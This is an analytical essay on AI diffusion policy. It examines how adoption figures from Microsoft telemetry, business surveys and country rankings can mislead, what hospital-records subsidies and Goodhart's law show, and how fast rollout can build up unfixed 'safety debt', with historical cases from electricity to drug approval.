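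The savings are rough estimates in any case. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* explains that workers who used AI in the past week estimate how many more hours they would have needed without it, choosing from brackets that run from less than one hour to more than four. Everyone else counts as having saved nothing. The survey would therefore miss any time an employee loses correcting a colleague's AI-written report or gains from a colleague's better work. It also doesn't measure what people did with the hours they saved.

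Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison with PCs because it ignores how many hours people use each technology and how much it costs to start. A family or firm that bought a PC in the early 1980s spent a lot of money and presumably expected a lot in return, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. The same number of users may therefore reflect much less commitment to AI than to PCs. Starting dates also matter. Comin and Mestieri date the PC from 1973 and the internet from 1983, which makes the spread of both look much slower, but a fair comparison would then have to date AI from before ChatGPT as well.

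People who think AI's spread is exceptional have good replies. Low cost is an advantage, and AI spreads quickly partly because earlier technologies already gave people the devices and networks it needs, whereas electricity had nothing similar to build on. Many people have also gone beyond trying AI once out of curiosity. Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, 39% of American workers used AI for work in an ordinary week. Individuals can also adopt AI without waiting for their employers, as the AI Futures Project points out. Yet even if AI spread faster than the PC, it would not be much of an exception, because technologies have been arriving sooner and sooner for two centuries.

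Whether AI is spreading faster than the PC or the internet did depends largely on the measure. It has probably gained first-time users faster, but the case for faster spread at work is weaker. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call current adoption "widespread but shallow". According to the St. Louis Fed's column of the same name (2026), in over 80% of occupations at least 20% of workers use AI. For over 40% of job tasks, at least 20% of the people who do the task use AI for it. The share of users reaches half in just 40% of occupations and under 3% of tasks. People with very similar jobs differ widely in whether they use AI, so a lack of suitable tasks can't fully explain the shallow adoption.

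Expert forecasts about the rest of the process are too unstable to be a good guide to how fast AI ought to spread. In the surveys of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, between surveys a year apart.

### What a faster rollout would have brought

An earlier calculation put the cost of a six-month delay at $15 billion in an invented country where 60 million workers would eventually use a technology worth $500 a year to each. It treated every year of use as equally valuable. Suppose instead that the technology is worth $50 a year to each user until firms reorganize their work around it, and $500 a year afterwards. If use reaches its ceiling before firms reorganize, and the delay doesn't change when they do, the loss is only $1.5 billion. If the delay also postpones the reorganization by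 six months, the loss is $15 billion again.

Historians would therefore need to know whether adopting a technology earlier leads firms to reorganize sooner. Electricity offers some evidence that it can. An engineer at a company that made electric motors recalled that factories had bought motors to save coal and then "found that they were making other savings than those that had been promised." Those firms learned from using the motors, and others could copy them. If more factories had installed motors in the 1880s, engineers might have worked out the advantages of unit drive sooner.

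But much of the productivity of 1920s factories did not depend on early purchases of motors. Cheap power required regional networks, and wages rose largely because immigration ended. A rush to buy motors early might also have produced the wrong kind of factory. Between 1899 and 1909, manufacturers generated the electricity for 60 to 70% of their motor capacity themselves, increasingly with steam, and some engineers still defended group drive in 1926. A subsidy for motors in 1900 would probably have paid for a lot of equipment that unit drive and cheap power from utilities soon made obsolete.

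A clean test would need similar countries or industries, some of which received a technology early for reasons unrelated to how ready they were for it. It would also have to follow them long enough to observe the reorganization as well as the adoption. None of these studies comes close to meeting those conditions. Britain and the United States differed in their schools, currencies and export markets, and countries with short adoption lags tend to have other advantages. There is no otherwise identical economy that bought its computers ten years later to compare with the American computer boom. A full test would also have to subtract the harm that came with wider use, such as electrical fires, date-code faults and insecure networks.

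History therefore supports only part of the first premise. A technology that nobody uses brings no benefit, and countries that remained far behind for decades probably lost a great deal as a result. But the benefit of electricity depended on redesigned factories, cheap power and suitable workers, which did not arrive at the same pace as the motors. For AI, the harm from a rule that delays first use by six months depends on what firms would have done with those months. AI helps in about 6% of American working hours, so most of the reorganization is probably still to come, and nobody has measured how much an earlier start would hasten it.

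## Whether adoption figures show that rules are working

Even if an earlier start with AI leads firms to reorganize sooner, a government that judges its rules by adoption must still treat its figures as evidence that the rules changed how many people use AI and that the extra use did some good. These are the second and third premises of the case for speed. Both require figures that are roughly comparable across countries, which are hard to find.

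### How Microsoft counts AI users

Microsoft publishes a quarterly ranking of countries that news outlets around the world report. In Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), the company defines its measure as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. It doesn't ask any of them. It works from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send back to the company unless their owners opt out. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the basic formula:

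AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

For the first term, the Microsoft team looks for visits to 19 AI sites and apps, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month, since many of them probably do most of their computing on another device. In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, most users opt out of sending data. The team then blends the country's figure with the global average, giving the average more weight when fewer people opt in, so a country that values privacy can look more average than it is. For example, if 40% of observed users in a hypothetical country use AI, the global average is 20%, and people opt in at half the usual rate, the country's figure becomes 30%.

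The adjustment for phones matters even more. The team assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they split their other internet use, and that using AI on one device doesn't affect a person's likelihood of using it on the other. If 30% of people use AI on a computer and the country's mobile traffic equals its desktop traffic, the team adds 30% for phones and subtracts 9% for people who use both, which gives 51%. But if the same people use AI on both devices, the true figure is 30%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap is probably larger than they assume, though they expect only a slight overestimate.

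The measure doesn't capture what people use AI for or how much they use it. One of the 19 sites is Character.ai, where people chat with invented personalities, so a teenager doing that counts the same as an engineer using AI to check a bridge design. AI inside other products, such as a bank's fraud detector or a hospital's sepsis alarm, doesn't count unless it takes people to one of the listed sites.

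Microsoft put the share of working-age people worldwide who use AI at 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% in the first. The American share rose from 31.3% to 33.0%, according to البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). The United States stayed in 21st place, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). For the United Arab Emirates, which ranks first, البيان gives a share of 73.3% and IT之家 gives 70.1%. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because Microsoft published 70.1% for the first quarter, and Küstür (2026), in *Yapay zekâ kullanımı yüzde 18,8'e çıktı*, also reports 73.3% for the second.

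MediaPost's headline *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) shows how a ranking can mislead. The U.S. adoption rate had grown by 1.7 percentage points in three months, faster than the global rate. The U.S. "stalled" only in the sense that it did not overtake the countries just above it in the ranking.

Microsoft's figure for the United States may also be wrong. In the St. Louis Fed's survey for the same quarter, 45% of employed Americans said they used generative AI for their job. About 72% of working-age Americans have a job, so these workers alone would make up about 32% of the working-age population. If both figures were right, hardly anyone would be using AI only at home, at school or while looking for work. Either the survey overstates use or Microsoft's figure is too low.

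### What business surveys count

Official statisticians ask firms directly, but their questions differ. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey originally asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services in the previous two weeks. Late in 2025 the bureau widened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting. The share of firms answering yes rose from about 10% to roughly 17%, but very little of that increase can have been real growth in AI use.

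| | US Census Bureau | Eurostat |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Employers of any size, outside farming | Firms with ten or more employees, outside farming and finance |
| What counts as use | AI in producing goods or services, then in any business function | At least one of a list of AI technologies, such as speech recognition or text mining |
| How often | Every two weeks | Every year |
| Result for 2025 | About 10%, then roughly 17% with the new wording | 20% |

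The last row can't safely be used to compare European and American firms. Depending on the month, European firms appear twice as likely to use AI, or only slightly more likely. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers, which make up almost four in five American employers. Size makes a great difference in Europe, where Eurostat found that 17% of small firms used AI in 2025, compared with 55% of large ones.

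Counting firms instead of people can also reverse how countries rank, and so which country's rules seem to be working better. In Microsoft's 2025 figures, France was fifth in the world, with 40.9% of people using AI, and Denmark was 19th, with 26.6%. In Eurostat's survey for 2024, Denmark led the EU with nearly 28% of firms using AI, while France had about 10%, below the EU average. This may be because the French use AI more at home and the Danes use it more in their companies, or Microsoft's adjustments may distort one of the figures.

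### Strict rules and high rankings

Four EU members are in the top ten of Microsoft's ranking of AI use for the second quarter of 2026, all well ahead of the United States, according to a list published by the Thai news agency InfoQuest in September 2026. The EU's AI Act is among the most comprehensive AI laws anywhere, so its members should rank low if strict rules held back the use of AI.

| Economy | Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | General AI law |
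|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% | None comparable |
| Ireland | 49.9% | EU AI Act |
| France | 49.6% | EU AI Act |
| Spain | 45.1% | EU AI Act |
| United Kingdom | 43.7% | None |
| Netherlands | 43.5% | EU AI Act |
| South Korea | 40.6% | AI Basic Act |
| United States | 33.0% | None at federal level |
| Germany | 32.3% | EU AI Act |

This is good evidence against the claim that a country with a strict AI law must fall behind, but it doesn't show that the AI Act does no harm to adoption, let alone that it helps. The Act takes effect in stages, and its main duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in June 2026. Those duties also fall mostly on organizations that build or deploy AI in areas such as hiring and credit, while Microsoft's measure mainly captures people opening a chatbot.

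Differences within the EU are harder to reconcile with the idea that the law determines adoption. Adoption is 50% in Ireland and 32% in Germany, and in the 2025 figures it was 41% in France and 15% in Romania. The same Act covers all four countries, so its text can't explain these gaps, though the countries may enforce it differently.

Income probably explains much of the difference in AI use between countries. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between countries' AI use and their output per person, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. AI use in the United States and Denmark is lower than expected for their income. The team lists public sentiment, education, use at work and regulation as possible reasons but doesn't try to separate their effects.

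Other differences between countries also make it hard to tell from adoption figures whether rules are working. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, skills, management and institutions among the constraints on adoption. Models work better in some languages than others, and Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that language affects adoption even after adjusting for income and internet access. Trust varies too. About 67% of people in the Emirates trust AI, compared with 32% of Americans, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption*. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) links the leading countries' position to their governments' early investment in networks and training and to those governments' own use of AI.

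A popular product can change adoption figures faster than any of these. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free model in January 2025, China's estimated share of AI users rose from 8% to 20% within months. A rule that took effect there that spring would have seemed highly effective even if it had contributed nothing to the rise.

AI adoption in South Korea rose 3.5 percentage points in the second quarter of 2026, the largest gain of any country, a few months after the country's AI Basic Act took effect. The Decoder reports that Microsoft had already listed the law among the drivers of Korea's rapid rise. The law may well have reassured some firms, but models were also getting better at Korean over the same period, and Microsoft credits part of Asia's growth to such improvements.

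A statistician could try to adjust for all of this, but there are only a few dozen rich countries and nearly as many plausible explanations. Someone would also have to score how strict each country's rules are. The United States has no general AI law, but its courts can award large damages and its medical and financial regulators have a lot of power, so whether it counts as lenient depends on what the AI is used for.

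### Privacy laws and hospital records

Comparing places within one country avoids many of these problems. In *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (2009), the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker did this for electronic medical records, which let hospitals store and exchange patient information by computer. About half of American states had passed laws restricting hospitals' release of health information, and Miller and Tucker asked whether hospitals in those states adopted the records more slowly.

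A privacy law might encourage hospitals to adopt digital records by reassuring patients, or discourage them by limiting the sharing of records between hospitals, which is much of the reason to go digital. The second effect was larger. *Management Science*, Health Imaging's news summary of the study, puts the reduction in adoption at 11% per three-year period, or 24% overall.

Miller and Tucker also found evidence of how the laws did this. In states without the laws, one hospital's adoption made a neighbouring hospital 7% more likely to adopt, but this effect disappeared in states with them, according to the University of Virginia, where Miller works. The pattern fits complaints from hospital administrators and software designers that the laws made exchanging records harder and more expensive.

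But states don't pass privacy laws at random. If people in some states worry more about privacy, they may both vote for such laws and dislike digital records, and anyone simply comparing states would then mistake the effect of that dislike for an effect of the law. In an earlier version of their paper, Miller and Tucker used sign-ups to the "Do Not Call" list, which blocks telemarketers, as a sign of how much people in each state valued privacy. Their results were similar when they accounted for this variation. The check is useful but imperfect, because people who value their privacy might discourage hospitals from adopting digital records even without a law.

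Slower adoption does harm only if the technology does some good, and Miller and Tucker went further than most research on regulation by testing whether it did. In *Can Health Care Information Technology Save Babies?* (2011), they followed American counties over 12 years, comparing deaths in the first month of life with the share of births in hospitals that had electronic records. When that share rose by 10%, deaths fell by 16 per 100,000 live births, when the national rate was roughly 450 to 490. The fall came mainly from conditions that need careful monitoring, where better records ought to help. A similar fall in deaths that records could not prevent would have suggested another explanation.

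They then used the privacy laws as a source of variation. If such laws affect newborns only by slowing the spread of records, comparing babies born in states with and without them is something like a natural experiment. They again found a strong decrease in deaths where records spread. They estimated that the technology cost about $531,000 for each life saved, which is cheap by the standards of American health policy.

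This is the best evidence that a well-meant rule can slow a beneficial technology and lead to deaths. It deserves more weight in the debate about AI than any ranking of countries, and supporters of fast diffusion would be right to cite it. But it doesn't prove that the states should have repealed their laws. Neither paper estimates the value of the privacy that patients kept, and some patients may have told their doctors things they would otherwise have hidden. The estimates also come from a period when hospitals could mostly choose whether to buy records systems.

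Later work by the same economists suggests that the wording of a privacy rule can matter more than its strictness. In *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine, and Genetic Testing* (2018), Miller and Tucker studied state laws on genetic tests for cancer risk. Laws that required informed consent discouraged people from taking the tests. Laws that gave patients control over whether their results were passed on to others encouraged testing, and laws against genetic discrimination made no difference. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that rules can speed or slow adoption depending on their design, and this study supports that better than their example of registered drones.

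### What people get from using AI

To find out whether use of AI is doing any good, a government needs to test the relation between use and benefit directly. It can't simply combine evidence that rules affect use with evidence that use tends to go with benefits, because two fairly strong correlations can exist without any overall connection. For example, if lenient rules and high use have a correlation of 0.7, and high use and large benefits do too, the correlation between lenient rules and large benefits can be anywhere from about −0.02 to 1.

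If AI adoption brings results, they should be easy to see in programming, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. Microsoft reports that "git pushes", or uploads of code changes, rose by 78% worldwide in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

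At the top of that range, the amount of coding behind each release more than doubled. Some of the extra work may have made programs safer or more reliable, which wouldn't be reflected in a count of releases. But even with faster coding, somebody still has to decide what a program should do, check it and persuade people to use it. An official who judged AI policy by coding activity would report six times the gain reported by one who counted releases, while one who counted downloads might report almost no gain.

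In education, even the direction of the effect varies. Three randomized trials reported in 2026 gave students access to AI tutors:

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Eight weeks of lessons in which teachers led the use of Google's Gemini tutor | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Small gains, much like those from Khan Academy without one |
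| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | Courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other classes in the same course |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, while a loss of 0.37 would drop that student to about the 36th. An adoption survey would count both the school in Sierra Leone and the American university as institutions that use AI to teach.

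The trials differ in too many ways to show why their results diverge. One plausible reason is that teachers in Sierra Leone directed the work, while university students who can use a tutor at any time may rely on it instead of thinking for themselves. The trials also measured different outcomes, and a final grade depends on more than a mathematics test does. Google has an interest in its tutor's success, though a randomized design limits how much that can affect the result. In Sierra Leone the stronger students gained most, so the average can rise while the gap between stronger and weaker students widens.

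Adoption figures can also include schools where students seldom use the technology. In Tennessee, students seldom used the AI tutor, but the state could still truthfully say that it had brought AI tutoring to all 18 schools. A later study might then conclude that AI tutoring does little, even though most students had hardly tried it.

### Paying hospitals to adopt

In the cases so far, observers merely measured adoption. The situation changes when a government pays people to raise the figures, as the United States did with electronic health records, the technology that Miller and Tucker studied. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act of 2009, or HITECH, offered hospitals and doctors money for using these records. The payments began in 2011 and eventually totalled more than $35 billion. From 2015, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, cut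 its payments to hospitals that had not complied.

Measured by adoption, the HITECH Act was a great success. The federal office for health information technology found that 9% of general hospitals had at least a basic electronic record in 2008 and 84% in 2015. Adoption might have risen anyway as computers got cheaper, but the law left out some hospitals, including psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, which can serve as a comparison group. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) calculated the average yearly increase in adoption for both groups in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*.

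| | Before the payments | After they began |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points a year | 14.2 points a year |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points a year | 3.3 points a year |

The annual gain in adoption rose by 11 percentage points among eligible hospitals and by about 3 among the others. Adler-Milstein and Jha use the difference, 7.9 points before rounding, as their estimate of the law's effect. This assumes that both groups would have sped up equally without the money, which is questionable because a psychiatric hospital has different needs from a general one. Even so, public policy can clearly change the pace of adoption by a lot.

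How much time the money bought is less clear. In *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (2015), David Dranove and colleagues studied independent hospitals, where adoption by their definition rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. They estimated that it would have reached 67% by then without the payments, and 77% by 2013. So the law brought this level of adoption forward by two years. Because most of the money went to hospitals that would have adopted anyway, each additional adoption cost about $48 million. (Their starting figure of 48% is about five times the official 9%, because they counted simpler systems. Anyone setting a target for adoption has to make that choice too.)

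Congress knew that hospitals might buy computers and leave them idle, so it paid for "meaningful use", and officials wrote detailed tests of what that meant. For instance, a hospital had to enter a certain share of drug orders electronically and record the smoking status of most of its patients. The tests were a serious attempt to measure how much hospitals used their computers, not just whether they bought them, and no current AI target does as much. China, for example, has set a goal for the "penetration" of AI devices and agents without defining the term.

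It was easier to pass the tests than to make them meaningful. One required that more than 5% of patients look at their records online or send them to someone. Doctors and hospitals protested that they couldn't control what patients did, and in 2015 officials lowered the requirement to a single patient. Exchange between hospitals also lagged far behind adoption. In 2015, 84% of hospitals had a basic electronic record system, but only 26% could electronically find, send and receive patients' information and add it to their own records.

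At least one supplier seems to have written software to pass a test rather than to serve doctors. The US Department of Justice said that eClinicalWorks, a large seller of health records software, had to show that its program could look up standard drug codes. It alleged that the company typed in only the 16 codes that the certifiers would test, instead of connecting the program to a full database. The company paid $155 million in 2017 to settle this and other allegations, without admitting liability. Doctors who bought the program could still count as adopters of certified technology.

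### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this observation its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure can lose its meaning even if everyone is honest, although people usually illustrate Goodhart's law with cheating of the kind eClinicalWorks allegedly did.

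Suppose that 100 hospitals are each considering a record system that costs $10 million, and that its value to them ranges evenly from nothing to $20 million. With no subsidy, the 50 hospitals that value it at more than $10 million buy it. Their average benefit is $15 million, so adoption is a fairly good sign that a hospital gains from the system. If the government then pays each adopter $8 million, every hospital that values the system at more than $2 million buys it, and adoption rises to 90.

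| | No payment | Payment of $8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that adopt | 50 | 90 |
| Average benefit per adopter | $15 million | $11 million |
| Total benefit | $750 million | $990 million |
| Total cost of the systems | $500 million | $900 million |
| Benefit minus cost | $250 million | $90 million |

Adoption grows by 80% while the net gain to society falls by almost two thirds, even though no hospital has cheated. Before the payment, a purchase showed that the hospital expected the system to be worth its price, but afterwards it shows only that the hospital expected the system to be worth at least $2 million.

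A defender of the subsidy can reasonably answer that hospitals ignore how their adoption benefits others. In this example the 40 extra adopters lose $4 million each on average, so the subsidy pays off if each brings other hospitals and their patients more than that. Miller and Tucker's finding that one hospital's adoption encourages its neighbours suggests that such benefits exist. Goel and Pearl make a similar argument for subsidizing the first firms to work out how to use AI. But the benefit to others depends on hospitals exchanging records, and in 2015 most could not do so fully. The adoption rate was most useful as a measure before the government started paying hospitals to adopt.

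This kind of selection may also help explain why the records did less for patients after HITECH than the study of newborns gave reason to hope. Hospitals that bought them early, with their own money, presumably had the most to gain. The later evidence is mixed. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (David Classen and colleagues, 2020) reported tests in which hospitals entered simulated drug orders of a sort that had injured or killed real patients. The systems gave a proper warning for 54% of these orders in 2009 and 66% in 2018. That is a real improvement, but after nine years and billions of dollars the systems still missed about a third of the dangerous orders.

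The change also took up doctors' time. Christine Sinsky and colleagues (2016), in *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice*, had observers follow 57 doctors through 430 hours of work. For every hour face to face with patients, the doctors spent nearly two on records and desk work, and many did another hour or two at home in the evening. Doctors had paperwork before computers, and the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how much of the burden was new. Still, a rising adoption rate would not show the hours doctors spent on this work.

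Hospital deaths followed the pattern that the history of electric motors would suggest, with improvement coming only after a delay. Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018), in *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Time to Mature*, counted the functions in each hospital's record system, such as electronic drug orders or doctors' notes, between 2008 and 2013. At the start, each function was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher in the 30 days after admission. As those functions matured, the rate fell by 0.09 points a year for each one, and functions added during the study were associated with larger falls. These are associations, and hospitals that kept adding functions may have been improving in other ways. If the relationship is causal, a minister who compared adoption with deaths in the first year would have concluded that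 the records increased deaths, while adoption figures alone would have shown neither the early harm nor the later benefit.

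## Whether fast diffusion can hide a build-up of unfixed hazards

If hospital record systems did raise death rates at first, the harm began around 2008, but researchers didn't describe it until 2018. The case for speed assumes, in its fourth premise, that harms like this show up in time and that people can then fix them. When they show up late, a country can have an excellent adoption figure while unfixed hazards build up.

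### From technical debt to safety debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with debt in 1992, in a report on a program for managing investments. He wrote that releasing a first, imperfect version of code is like borrowing money. A little debt speeds up the work if the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. If they don't, the interest is the extra effort they need whenever they build on the imperfect part. Cunningham later defended early release as a good way to learn what a program ought to do.

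Machine learning adds debts that ordinary software doesn't have, as D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Programmers can divide an ordinary program into parts, so that a fault in one does limited damage to the others. A trained model mixes all its inputs together, so changing one of them can change every result. Other teams may also start relying on a model's output without telling its makers, who then can't know what a correction will break. These debts are hard to notice because the system keeps producing plausible results.

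Technical debt mostly burdens the firm that took it on. A 2026 conference paper, *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, points out that the harm from neglected safety problems falls largely on third parties. It adds that closing a safety gap may require solving an open scientific problem, and that attackers or AI systems may exploit the gap in the meantime. The paper is mainly about developers whose safeguards suit today's models but won't work on more capable ones. It proposes a register, somewhat like public accounts, of "debt cards" that link each safety claim to the evidence for it and the decisions that rest on it.

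Who bears the harm from unfixed hazards matters a great deal for diffusion. A firm has much less reason to keep track of these hazards when they will harm its customers or patients rather than the firm itself, and its sales figures won't show them.

### A backlog behind a good adoption curve

In an invented country, 1 million people start using an AI product in the first year, and the number of new users doubles every year after that. Every million new users bring 10 hazards, for example because each bank and hospital connects the product to its own systems differently. The country has enough engineers and inspectors to fix 20 hazards a year.

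Let B(t) be the number of unfixed hazards at the end of year t, n(t) the number of new users in millions, h the number of hazards per million and c the number that people can fix in a year. Then

B(t) = B(t − 1) + h × n(t) − c

except that B can't fall below zero.

| Year | New users (millions) | New hazards | Hazards fixed | Unfixed at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
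| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 16 | 160 | 20 | 220 |

For two years the country fixes every hazard. By the end of year five it has 31 million users and a strong adoption curve, but 220 of the 310 hazards that came with those users remain unfixed. Even if nobody else adopted the product, clearing the backlog would take another 11 years.

The accident statistics might give no warning either. Suppose that a hazard, such as a wire that slowly works loose, takes two years to cause its first accident, and that inspectors always fix the oldest hazards first. They clear the 20 left over from year three by the end of year four, so the country has no accidents in all five years. In year six, at least 40 hazards from year four begin to cause accidents, and in year seven most of the 160 from year five do too.

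Slower adoption would prevent the backlog. The same 31 million people could start using the product at a rate of 2 million a year without any hazard going unfixed, but the last users would wait more than 15 years. That wait would be absurd if the hazards were minor. Employing more people to fix hazards would avoid the delay. If repair capacity doubled every year along with the number of new users, there would be no backlog.

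Repair capacity is rarely as fixed as it is in this example, but it can still fall far behind. OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts internet traffic, protected a large share of the world's websites in 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been in the released program for two years. The project had one full-time employee and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Its millions of indirect users had added almost nothing to its capacity for repair.

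The idea that hazards multiply with users is more doubtful. When everyone uses the same program and its maker can update every copy, one fix reaches them all. An extra million users may then bring no new hazards, though they increase the damage an existing hazard can cause before someone fixes it. The invented example fits AI better where organizations adapt a model to their own data and procedures, which is also where most of the economic benefit probably lies.

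Adoption doesn't double forever. On a logistic curve, new use arrives fastest at the midpoint, at a rate of rK/4 per year, where r is the growth rate and K is the final level of use. So doubling r doubles the peak rate at which hazards arrive, even though the eventual total is the same. The backlog keeps growing past the midpoint until new hazards arrive more slowly than people can fix old ones. It therefore peaks after adoption has begun to slow, when a government that tracks only speed would be focused on other problems.

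### Wiring, date codes and internet protocols

Early electric wiring started fires, and insurers paid for the damage. In 1893 William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector from Boston, came to Chicago to examine the wiring at the World's Fair. The next year, with insurers' backing, he opened a small laboratory there to test electrical products. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories. By the mid-1890s the United States had several competing sets of wiring rules, and in 1897 insurers, engineers and architects agreed on a single National Electrical Code.

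This seems to support the fourth premise, because people noticed the fires and dealt with the causes, but they also had a lot of time. The code appeared about 15 years after New York's first generating station, when few factories ran on electric motors. Testing laboratories and wiring rules were in place before most of the diffusion. Insurers also had a reason to trace fires to their causes and could refuse cover to anyone who ignored the rules.

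Even with the code in force, a quick change in practice could create a large hazard. When copper became expensive in the mid-1960s, American builders switched to aluminium for home wiring, which the code allowed. They used it in about two million homes between 1965 and 1973. Aluminium expands and contracts more than copper as it heats and cools, so over the years connections at sockets and switches can loosen and overheat. A count of newly wired homes would not have revealed this hazard. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that homes wired with aluminium before 1972 were 55 times as likely as copper-wired ones to have an outlet connection that had become a fire hazard.

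Programmers stored years as two digits to save expensive memory, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Robert Bemer was warning about this hazard in the 1970s, long before it did any damage, but most organizations did nothing until the 1990s. By then they had written far more programs that relied on dates, and the US Department of Commerce put the American cost of repairs at about $100 billion.

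Few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000. Some countries that had done much less to prepare also had little trouble, so part of the money was probably wasted. But some failures were not obvious. A computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and so gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff didn't discover the error until May, even though people around the world had been looking for this kind of fault. Unlike most hazards, the date problem also had a fixed deadline, which focused people's attention on it.

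The internet's designers built its basic protocols for a small group of universities and research laboratories whose staff largely trusted each other. The original email protocol did not verify senders' identities. The protocol that directs traffic between networks lets each network announce which addresses it can reach, and neighbouring networks normally accept these announcements without checking them. In 2008 Pakistan's main telecommunications company tried to block YouTube inside the country, but its routing announcement spread to other networks and cut off much of the world from the site for about two hours.

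The remedy is for owners of internet addresses to publish signed records that other networks can check. These records did not cover half of the internet's routes until about 2024, more than 15 years after the YouTube incident. In the 1980s, a handful of laboratories could have made the change in a few weeks, but by the time the danger was plain, tens of thousands of networks had to take part, and each gained little by going first.

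In all of these cases people eventually found the hazard, and the benefits of electricity, computers and the internet far outweighed the damage. History therefore gives no reason to think that safety debt generally outweighs a technology's value, but it does give reason to doubt that harms will become apparent when adopters need to know about them.

### What happened when drug approval got faster

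The best evidence on the benefits and dangers of speed comes from medicines, because American law has changed the pace of drug approval more than once and researchers have measured the effects. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has judged it safe and effective. Faster review gets useful drugs to patients sooner, but if it is hasty it may also let a dangerous one through.

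The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against delay in 1973, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The number of new drugs fell from about 41 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards. Peltzman found little sign that the missing drugs would have been useless, and estimated that the law cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions. Introductions had begun to fall before 1962, so the law may not explain the whole decline.

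In 1992 Congress moved in the opposite direction with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies paid the FDA fees, and the agency promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under this law and its renewals saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To get a worst-case estimate of the harm, they blamed faster review for every later safety withdrawal and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Even then, the estimated loss was only about 56,000 years of life. In a related paper, Philipson and Sun found a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, so even the smallest gain exceeds the largest cost.

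This strongly supports speed, but the 56,000 is an upper limit only on the harm from drugs that companies withdrew. Most safety problems found after approval don't lead to withdrawal. A study of 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, reported in HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics*, counted 123 later safety events: three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious kind) and 59 safety announcements. Drugs that stay on sale with a warning presumably do more good than harm overall, but patients who took them before the warning faced a risk their doctors didn't know about.

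Daniel Carpenter, who studies the FDA at Harvard, suspected that the deadlines themselves caused trouble. In March 2008 he and his colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA objected that its own records of approval times were different. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation at the FDA, dismissed the idea that deadlines affected safety and said the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready".

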